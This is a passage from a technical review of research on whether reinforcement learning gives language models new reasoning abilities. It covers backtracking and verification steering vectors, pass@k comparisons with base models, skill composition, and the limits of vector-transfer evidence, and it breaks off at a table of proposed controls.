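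The closest candidate for such a vector comes from Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three distilled R1 models and Qwen3-4B. On grade-school problems, the distilled models carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. These models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%.

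Phan and colleagues computed a "critique vector" by subtracting the mean activations on final answers that followed sound reasoning from the mean activations on final answers that followed corrupted reasoning. Adding the vector made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Under the logit lens, the vector promotes "Wait" in the 32B distilled model and "wrongly" in Qwen3-4B. These experiments cover only reasoning models. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) transfers steering vectors, but only from one distilled model to two other reasoning models.

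Other work shows that models without reasoning training have a signal that verification could use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its solution was wrong. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a random wrong solution gets a higher error score than a random right one (0.5 is chance), was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B on new problems and 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yet when asked how confident they were, the models gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave right ones.

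Yuan and colleagues then removed the error direction during generation. This raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But the experiment only tests whether removing a sign of error prevents the error. In verification, a stronger error signal would prompt the model to look again. They did not report whether adding the direction makes a model check its work, a test that would distinguish repurposing from timing.

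Zhu and colleagues came closest to that test in base models with their reflection vector. However, the vector combines checking with changes of approach, and the team did not count how often the steered models did either. Forcing Qwen2.5 7B to continue with the word "wait" raised its MATH-500 score by only 1.2 points, a tenth of the vector's gain, so the vector must do more than insert the word.

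The most recent evidence suggests that the error signal stays the same during RL. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted three kinds of arithmetic error into solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints of an RL run. AUROC for one kind stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a range no larger than the measurement error, and was equally flat for the other two. However, accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint was also at step 200, so the study would have missed an early change like the one in the RL run that Du and colleagues followed, where features gained most of their added strength in the first 50 steps.

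*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) shows how to run the missing experiment, though it studies a different skill, how models learn to trust evidence in the prompt over what they remember. It estimated a direction for this skill in the starting model, before any further training. Adding the direction made the starting model rely more on the prompt, and steering the trained models against it suppressed the gains from two supervised forms of training. Running the same tests with an error direction, and counting real checks rather than the word "Wait", would make the evidence on verification comparable to the evidence on backtracking.

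## What base models already write when sampled many times

Base models' own text is also evidence of what they contain. If a base model sometimes backtracks without steering or borrowed text, its earlier layers must already produce a suitable signal, and its later layers must already respond to it. RL then only needs to make backtracking more frequent, without creating a new mechanism. If a base model never backtracks, we can't tell from its text whether it lacks the signal or the response to it.

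### Verification and backtracking before RL

The same RL recipe can help one base model far more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on CountDown, the number puzzle from the verification experiments. Both models scored poorly at first. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%.

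GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviors in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

The researchers tested whether the missing behaviors were holding Llama back by priming it, which meant fine-tuning it before RL on 1,000 CountDown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during RL. Priming with blank or placeholder reasoning left Llama's accuracy at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone weren't enough. Solutions that showed the right behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. In the model primed with all four behaviors, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other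 two.

Priming on CountDown solutions might have taught Llama something specific to the puzzle, so the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to contain the four behaviors. Llama again matched Qwen after RL. Continued pretraining on similar text with few of these behaviors helped little.

The Qwen results favor the timing and amplification hypotheses, since Qwen already showed these behaviors before RL. Llama first had to learn them by imitating examples. That fits the failure of backtracking vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, since the model may have had no backtracking response for them to trigger. But the priming results can't show whether the examples created a new signal or connected an existing one to a new response.

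The RL run was also short. It sampled four answers to each of 256 problems per step for 250 steps, or about 256,000 answers, a twentieth of R1-Zero's total. Llama might have produced a rare but useful form of backtracking in a longer run.

### How pass@k works

Counting behaviors doesn't show whether a base model can solve the problems that its RL-trained version solves. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of independent attempts, then

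pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 5% per sample, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If RL raises p to 40%, pass@1 rises by 35 points but pass@64 rises by less than 4, because pass@64 was already close to 100%. Pass@k measures how reliably a model solves problems when k is small, and how many it can solve at all when k is large.

Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, at least as many as k, and counting the c correct ones:

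pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises one rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

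### Where base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with few samples in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) reported similar results for newer Qwen models on 120 AIME problems. The table gives scores in percent before and after RL.

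| Study | Starting model and test | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH, 150 steps | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH, 450 steps | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500, 450 steps | 34.5 → 76.3 | 96.2 → 95.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 |
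| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 → 28.3 | 68.3 → 66.8 |

Most of the differences at 256 samples are small, and the main exception is the five-point drop after 450 steps. Of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared on Omni-MATH, three matched the base model or scored slightly above it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that RL failed to expand the range of problems these models can solve than that it narrowed that range.

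The models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems with repeated sampling, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. This is consistent with the study by Du and colleagues, in which a base model solved 29 grade-school problems within 64 samples.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model already contains the RL-trained model's lines of reasoning. They found that the RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens high probability on average. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity can be low even if the base model would rarely choose a few crucial tokens. Suppose the base model gives 990 of an answer's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is 1.16, barely above the 1.11 it would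 be if every token had a probability of 0.9, but the chance of choosing all ten unlikely tokens is 1 in 10²⁰.

RL does more than make a base model's most likely answers even more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a sampling method that raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered 18 to 27% of RL's gain on MATH-500, depending on the model, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The method favors likely answers whether or not they are correct, while RL uses a reward to choose among them.

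DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher, while RL as currently practiced stays within the base model's limits.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high pass@k can come partly from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each. Language models don't guess uniformly, but they can still reach the right number through bad reasoning.

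One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues present as correct shows both real backtracking and this kind of luck. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Qwen2.5-7B first gets a negative number and writes that "there is an error in our calculations. Let's re-evaluate the problem." The model is backtracking in response to an actual contradiction, but Ward and colleagues' count would not have included this passage because it doesn't use the word "wait".

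After another failed attempt, the model returns to its first equation and gets the correct answer, 73, but only because two errors cancel. It totals the four groups as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter version of pass@k that counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and an RL-trained version of that model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the stricter version on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

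The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorized the answers. The gap was less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 problems, because the base model soon found correct reasoning there too. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. If, for example, 20% of attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 10% of the time, overall accuracy is 26%. The advantage formula used to train R1-Zero then gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36, so training favors correct reasoning on average. But about 31% of the right answers still come from flawed reasoning, and training reinforces those too. In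 Wen and colleagues' own RL run, many right answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

Hand checks by Yue and colleagues limit this criticism. Among the hardest grade-school problems each model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution from the base model, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. On the hardest AIME problems each model solved, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. These samples are small and come from a 7-billion-parameter pair, so they don't contradict the results for the 32-billion-parameter pair. The automated checker may also be biased against a base model that skips steps, because it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate.

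### Problems the starting model hardly ever solves

The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short or too narrow for RL to find anything new. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, pursued this suspicion by training a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more kinds of task. Wen and colleagues note that the Nvidia researchers reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

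*The Invisible Leash* (2025) separately measures ProRL on puzzles, including graph coloring, in which neighboring points of a network must have different colors. On the standard version, ProRL solved every puzzle with one sample, while the starting model solved 14% with one sample and 100% with 64. With 15 points per network, the starting model solved 10% with one sample and needed 512 to reach 100%. With 20 points, the starting model solved none with one or two samples, while ProRL solved 88% with one and 98% with two.

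The paper counts the 20-point puzzles as an expansion of what the model can solve, but also lists tasks on which ProRL's coverage shrank. The starting model was already a distilled reasoning model, so the result is about what long RL adds after imitation.

A July 2026 study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, makes it possible to see what RL has added. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then used RL to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

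Before RL, the model solved 62.5% of the easiest problems within 1,024 samples, 18.75% of those at the second of five difficulty levels, and 6.25% of those at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the top two levels. After RL on only the first three levels, the model reliably solved problems at the top two levels within 16 samples.

Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each rewrite. The model first got better at applying single rules. It then began to merge them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps.

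Another method, which fine-tuned the model only on its own successful answers, produced many more invalid shortcuts. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including the bad ones. RL also used failed answers, so it could suppress steps that were more common in failures than in successes.

In this setting RL did more than choose among complete solutions that the model already produced at a useful rate. But it only added a shorter way to apply old rules, and the original model might have solved the hard problems with a larger token budget. The experiment also doesn't show that the base model had zero probability of solving them. A solution that occurs once in 100,000 samples would probably not appear among the 32,768 drawn for the top two levels, but it would appear about 50 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

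Training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits produced a similar result. After RL, the model solved problems within 16 samples that it had rarely solved in 1,024 samples before training, and its shortcuts also worked with new variables.

### Learning to combine old skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. Each skill was a function that transforms a string. If f reverses a string and g repeats it, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "cbacba". The model first learned the individual functions, and RL then taught it combinations it had not seen. The model could then chain more than two functions, though RL had not trained it on chains that long. Its ability to combine skills also transferred to a different task for which it knew only the individual skills. Next-token training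 on the same data produced none of these results.

Other experiments found limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on pairs of separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that required both. The training rewarded each skill only separately, so it didn't encourage the models to combine them. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills didn't reliably teach models to combine them, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

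When RL rewards combining skills, the ability to combine them can extend well beyond the training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on unlinked problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained with RL on CountDown could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones.

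Rewarding a model for combining skills isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained short modular arithmetic problems. RL greatly improved a model's performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had seen examples of two-part chains before RL. Without such examples, RL didn't help, even though the model had every individual skill. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the results for string functions.

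*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. It measures whether a model can perform each skill separately before RL, and how often it produces a complete solution. If the model does both, RL can make complete solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, RL may teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed and earn a reward. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first.

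In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints had mastered every skill but did not improve during RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills was enough for RL to work. The models that learned string functions may have occasionally composed them correctly before RL, while the models that failed on arithmetic chains may not have.

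In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of how traits spread in training, a trait's spread also depends on its starting rate, though a rarer trait can still come to dominate if the training is more diverse. The model describes traits that start out rare, so it doesn't explain how RL could create one that is absent.

By late 2026, the dispute is largely about which starting points let RL expand what a model can solve. On standard mathematics benchmarks, most of the gain from ordinary RL comes from more reliably solving problems the base model can sometimes solve. On controlled tasks, RL can make very rare or unseen combinations routine. The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. According to Qu's summary, direct RL could improve performance at both small and large k, while supervised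 training followed by RL mostly made the model more consistent.

### Why abilities and internal directions can come apart

Training can add an ability without adding a new direction. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so pass@1024 is only about 1.5%. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. This looks like a new ability on a pass@k chart, but the model might only be using the same internal directions more reliably.

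ProRL may be an example of RL adding an ability without adding features. After long RL, its model could solve some puzzles that the starting model almost never solved. This appears to be the same Nemotron model in which Minder and colleagues found no new features with their better crosscoder. They didn't run the crosscoder on those puzzles in particular, so it may have missed new features, but both findings can be true if RL combined old features or used them more consistently.

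Conversely, training can change a model's internals without changing its pass@k. A model that tries many combinations could have the same pass@k as one that carefully checks a single combination, because pass@k counts correct answers regardless of the method used. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen at first wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in RL it tried one combination after another without commenting on them.

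With 256 samples, the Qwen3-4B base model and its RL-trained version solved almost the same share of AIME problems, but their answers were very different. The base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer, while the RL-trained version wrote it about 5.7 times and gave answers twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced tokens in the base model's answers with the RL-trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's (about 4% of positions), much as in *Sparse but Critical*. This hybrid nearly matched the RL-trained model at one sample and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 samples, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Its advantage over the base model's 61.6% is less certain, because the confidence interval just includes zero. RL had therefore taught the model useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256.

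Few of those choices expressed hesitation. In the hybrid's successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times, words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up about 2% of the substitutions, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The base model could already write the word, but writing it more often helped only when something else determined where to put it.

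## What vector transfer can and cannot prove

A base model's text doesn't show which internal signals produced it, so the evidence for reused directions comes mainly from experiments that move vectors between models. Ward and colleagues found that a vector computed from the base model's activations makes the reasoning model backtrack. They inferred that the base model must already represent something the reasoning model uses to backtrack, but the result could have several other explanations.

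### Many vectors can have the same effect

A vector that works may be one of many. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector as the right one. For a small strength α,

change in logits ≈ αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry gives the change in one logit per unit of change in one coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0, the vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, and

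J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect.

Two vectors that point in noticeably different directions can have exactly the same effect on the logits. Suppose activations have three coordinates, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (2, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 2 and does not change the second. The vector v₀ = (1, 1, −1) changes neither, because its contributions cancel in both rows. Adding 3v₀ to v gives (5, 3, −3), which also raises only the first logit, by 2. The cosine between v and this new vector is about 0.76, close to the 0.74 between the base-derived and reasoning-derived backtracking vectors.

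Real models may not have an exact null space. J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so no direction has to have zero effect. J also changes with the text, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space at every position. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and conclude that about 94% of Llama's activation space is inert. But 200 prompts can show variation around the mean in at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of which directions affect the later layers. Directions in which activations rarely vary can also have strong effects, since the vectors that Cai and colleagues trained lay mostly in such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they haven't verified that their estimate matches J's null space.

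### What the tests of non-uniqueness show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added ten different random vectors, each orthogonal to the trait vector v, to v one at a time, and used classifiers to score the steered outputs on 100 prompts. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average difference between steering with v alone and steering with v plus a random vector was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

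The sum of v and the random vector still contains all of v, so the test shows only that adding the random vector did little harm, not that the random vector can steer the model. The random vectors have length 1, while v keeps whatever length the averaging produces. If v has length 10, the addition rotates it by less than 6 degrees and makes it 0.5% longer, so even a vector with a strong effect of its own would hardly change the result.

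In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath make the random vector as long as v and get a very different result. Adding it moved the next-token logits 54 to 105% as far as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. They emphasize a different ratio, the shift from adding the orthogonal vector to v divided by the distance between the outputs for v and for an unrelated random vector, which is 0.47 to 0.73. However, this ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if all these vectors moved the logits equally far in perpendicular directions, so a ratio below 1 does not show that the orthogonal vector is inert.

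They also compared each v with the direction along which activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with one or the other gave outputs that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This would be better evidence that v is not unique if each steered model had also been compared with the unsteered one and both vectors had clearly changed the trait. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors point in largely opposite directions and give similar scores, which we would also see if neither had much effect.

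Vectors that each work alone give better evidence that different directions can produce similar behavior. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares directions extracted with a probe to directions learned by fine-tuning. The two methods led to similar behavior on most tasks, but on one instruction-following dataset the average absolute cosine between their directions was only 0.01 to 0.03, about what chance would produce. The orthogonal vectors that Cai and colleagues trained for reasoning also support this.

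The base-derived vector is probably not the only backtracking direction. The inference requires just one signal that the reasoning model responds to, but if there are others, that weakens the claim that the base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors work for the same reason. Researchers could split the base-derived vector into a part parallel to the reasoning-derived vector and a part perpendicular to it. Steering with each part separately, scaled to the same length, would show whether the parallel part causes the backtracking.

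### Fine-tuned models share coordinates with their base

The same direction could easily mean different things in two unrelated models, because each learns its own arrangement of features. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) therefore translates directions between model families by comparing how the models represent a shared set of anchor texts. A reasoning model starts with its base model's weights, so it doesn't need this translation. Most of the base model's directions should still work in the reasoning model unless training rearranges the network.

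Steering vectors often transfer from earlier to later versions of a model, including vectors for traits that have little to do with reasoning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for traits such as malice and flattery from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from a checkpoint only 0.22% of the way through pretraining could still steer the final instruction-tuned model. Their cosine with the corresponding vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, so a vector can still work after the best direction for its trait has changed substantially.

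An even closer comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in the backtracking experiment. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed a vector for whether a statement is true, both in this model and in two fine-tuned versions of it. Adding or subtracting the vector flips the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the base model's vector scored within 0.04 of the model's own vector in each fine-tuned model, on all six test sets.

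The same pattern appeared in the reasoning model, where both backtracking vectors worked about equally well. This pattern does not show that instruction tuning gave the truth direction a new use. We should therefore expect most directions to transfer successfully into the reasoning model, and the evidence for repurposing depends on the vector's failure in the base model.

The cosine of 0.74 is just as hard to interpret when the only comparison is with random vectors. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, one set of vectors for different kinds of hint had average cosines of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, depending on the model. Vectors for different things can evidently be that similar when researchers construct them in the same way. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, the directions for trusting the prompt over memory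 before and after training had cosines of 0.915 to 0.987 with each other. By that standard 0.74 is low, although that training used a few thousand examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000.

Researchers could determine whether distillation changed the backtracking direction more or less than most by computing vectors for unrelated behaviors, such as quoting a date or switching to French, in the same Llama pair. A typical cosine of 0.95 between the two models' vectors would mean that distillation changed the backtracking direction more than most, while 0.5 would mean that it preserved this direction unusually well. Ward and colleagues' deduction and set-up vectors show that not every vector causes backtracking, but not how well other behaviors transfer.

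### The text came from the reasoning model

Both backtracking vectors came from text that the distilled model wrote. The base model only processed this text, so its activations may reflect a property of the text that is unrelated to how the base model solves problems.

The baseline is an average over the same reasoning traces, so subtracting it removes anything common to all of the text, such as its informal tone. The resulting vector reflects whatever distinguishes the words shortly before a change of approach. That could be a flaw in the argument, but it could also be a tentative phrase, a newly stated result or a question.

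The vector might also reflect earlier hesitation. Suppose that 40% of backtracking sentences come soon after another "Wait", compared with 10% of other sentences. A base model that tracks repeated words will then have different average activations in the two groups, even if it can't detect mistakes. Measuring activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence excludes the upcoming "Wait" from the vector, but not earlier ones. Hu and colleagues found that earlier hesitation words contribute to new ones in a distilled model.

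A vector of this kind could still make the reasoning model backtrack, since that model may have learned to hesitate when the preceding text is tentative or hesitant. Training would then have reused a feature of the base model, consistent with the repurposing hypothesis. But the feature would represent a cue in the writing rather than a judgment about the argument, so it would be wrong to call it a latent reasoning ability.

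The remedy is to compute the vector from text the base model wrote. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for personas. They described a character to the base model, let it continue the story, and kept only the coherent continuations in which a judge found the trait. For backtracking, Qwen2.5 would be a better choice than Llama because Qwen base models already revise their work fairly often. Researchers could also remove every "Wait" and "Hmm" from the existing traces, then check whether the vector changes.

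### Why a failed transfer doesn't prove novelty

A vector may fail only because the experimenter used it badly, for example by applying it at the wrong layer. In *Context-Grounding Gains*, subtracting the starting model's direction from a trained Llama model at layer 15 lowered the rate at which the model followed the prompt by 20 percentage points compared with a random vector. At layer 21, the layer that had worked in a small Qwen model, the effect was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

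The right strength varies as well. The average activation in that study had a length of about 104 in Qwen and 27 in Llama, so a vector of length 20 was a 19% push in one and a 75% push in the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling every vector to the model they are steering:

h′ = h + cμ v/|v|

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.2 always means a push of 20% of that length. Comparisons between a base model and its reasoning version should use the same scaling, even though those two probably differ less than Qwen and Llama do.

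A single failed transfer can be misleading, as experiments on refusal show. Du, Li and colleagues added the refusal vector from base Llama-3.1-8B to models answering harmless requests. With this vector, the base model refused 59% of requests and a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 85%, but Meta's instruction-tuned version refused only 8%. When they instead added the vector from the supervised version, Meta's version refused 98%.

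The base vector works in the supervised model, and the supervised model's vector works in Meta's model, but the base vector doesn't work in Meta's model. Testing only the last pair might have led researchers to conclude that Meta's training created refusal from nothing, even though the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests. The researchers added each vector at its natural length, so scaling the vectors up might have changed the result.

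Refusal vectors from chat models work in some base models, while vectors from the base may fail in the chat model. The reverse holds for backtracking, where the base-derived vector works in the reasoning model but the reasoning-derived vector fails in the base. The backtracking asymmetry is good evidence that the two Llama models respond differently to the same added vector, which both the repurposing and the new-direction hypotheses predict.

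The difference-of-means method may also be at fault. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted vectors with trained ones on nine behaviors in 18 models. The trained vectors, one per layer, scored 0.68 on average. The extracted vectors scored 0.17, even though the researchers used the test instructions to choose the best of six variants. Both kinds were about equally good at making models write in bullet points, but only the trained vectors had some success at making them write in French or talk like a pirate. The extracted vectors had no positive effect on those two behaviors.

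A base model that doesn't respond to an extracted backtracking vector might still respond to a trained one. The hybrid experiments are some evidence against this for Llama-3.1-8B, since they used trained vectors and recovered essentially none of the gap. However, those vectors were trained to predict the distilled model's next tokens, not to make the base model revise its work.

Vector transfer can also fail because no constant vector can produce the behavior. Backtracking at the right moment, for example, depends on what the model has just written, so adding a constant vector can help only if later layers supply that information. This may be why steering couldn't supply the original model with the arithmetic features that an RL-trained model needed. Such a failure shows a limit of the method, and we can't infer from it what the base model represents.

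### Effects that a model never produces by itself

Trained vectors have the opposite weakness. They are optimized only for their effect on the model's behavior, so they may produce it through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this problem for a method called subspace patching. The method runs a model on one input but replaces the part of its activation along a direction v with the corresponding part from another input. If v has length 1, and p and p′ are the projections of the two activations onto v, then

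h patched = h + (p′ − p)v

If the output changes as it would with the other input, researchers usually infer that v carries the relevant information.

Makelov and colleagues give a tiny network in which this inference fails. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Since the second value is always zero, the output equals x and comes entirely from the third value. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. The patch uses the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which is always zero without the patch.

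They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions two people and then has one of them hand something over, the model correctly names the other person as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction inside one MLP so that patching along it would make the model favor the wrong name. The patch reduced the right name's logit advantage by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly increased the advantage. They even found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

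Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They apply the same test to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the one the network uses. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so by this test the correct explanation would also be rejected. They also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

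The reply gives good reasons not to rely on that test alone. But the underlying problem remains, because an intervention can still use a pathway that is normally inactive. Both groups agree that the method works in the residual stream, where patching along a trained direction changed the predicted name in about 70 to 75% of cases and removing the ignored part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there for this reason. At the layer they tested, they found no direction that all later components ignore, which is also a reason to doubt that steering vectors there have a large exact null space.

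The illusion in its original form doesn't apply to the backtracking vectors, because steering adds a fixed vector without reading anything from the activation. Any part of the vector that the network ignores therefore has no effect. The normally inactive part is still a concern. In the tiny network, adding 1 to the second hidden value raises the output by 2, though the network never uses that value. A trained steering vector could work the same way. The base-derived backtracking vector is less exposed to this problem because it comes from averages rather than a search for an effect, although Ward and colleagues did use the effect to choose the layer and token window.

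To show that a base model ordinarily uses a direction found by RL, researchers would have to find that the model's activations reach the steered values without steering, or that removing the direction makes the behavior disappear.

Rank-1 LoRAs can build the kind of pathway that Makelov and colleagues describe. It could correctly explain what training added, even though it would be misleading as an account of the original model.

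### Controls for a decisive study

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* includes several of the necessary controls. The researchers computed their direction before any training, compared every intervention with random vectors of the same length, and checked for side effects. At the strongest setting that passed those checks, adding the direction to the starting model recovered 35% of the gain from preference training. Subtracting it from the trained models reduced the gain but also produced more answers that favored neither the prompt nor memory, so some of the reduction may reflect general damage.

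A comparable study of backtracking would need the controls below.

| Control | What it would separate |
|---|---|
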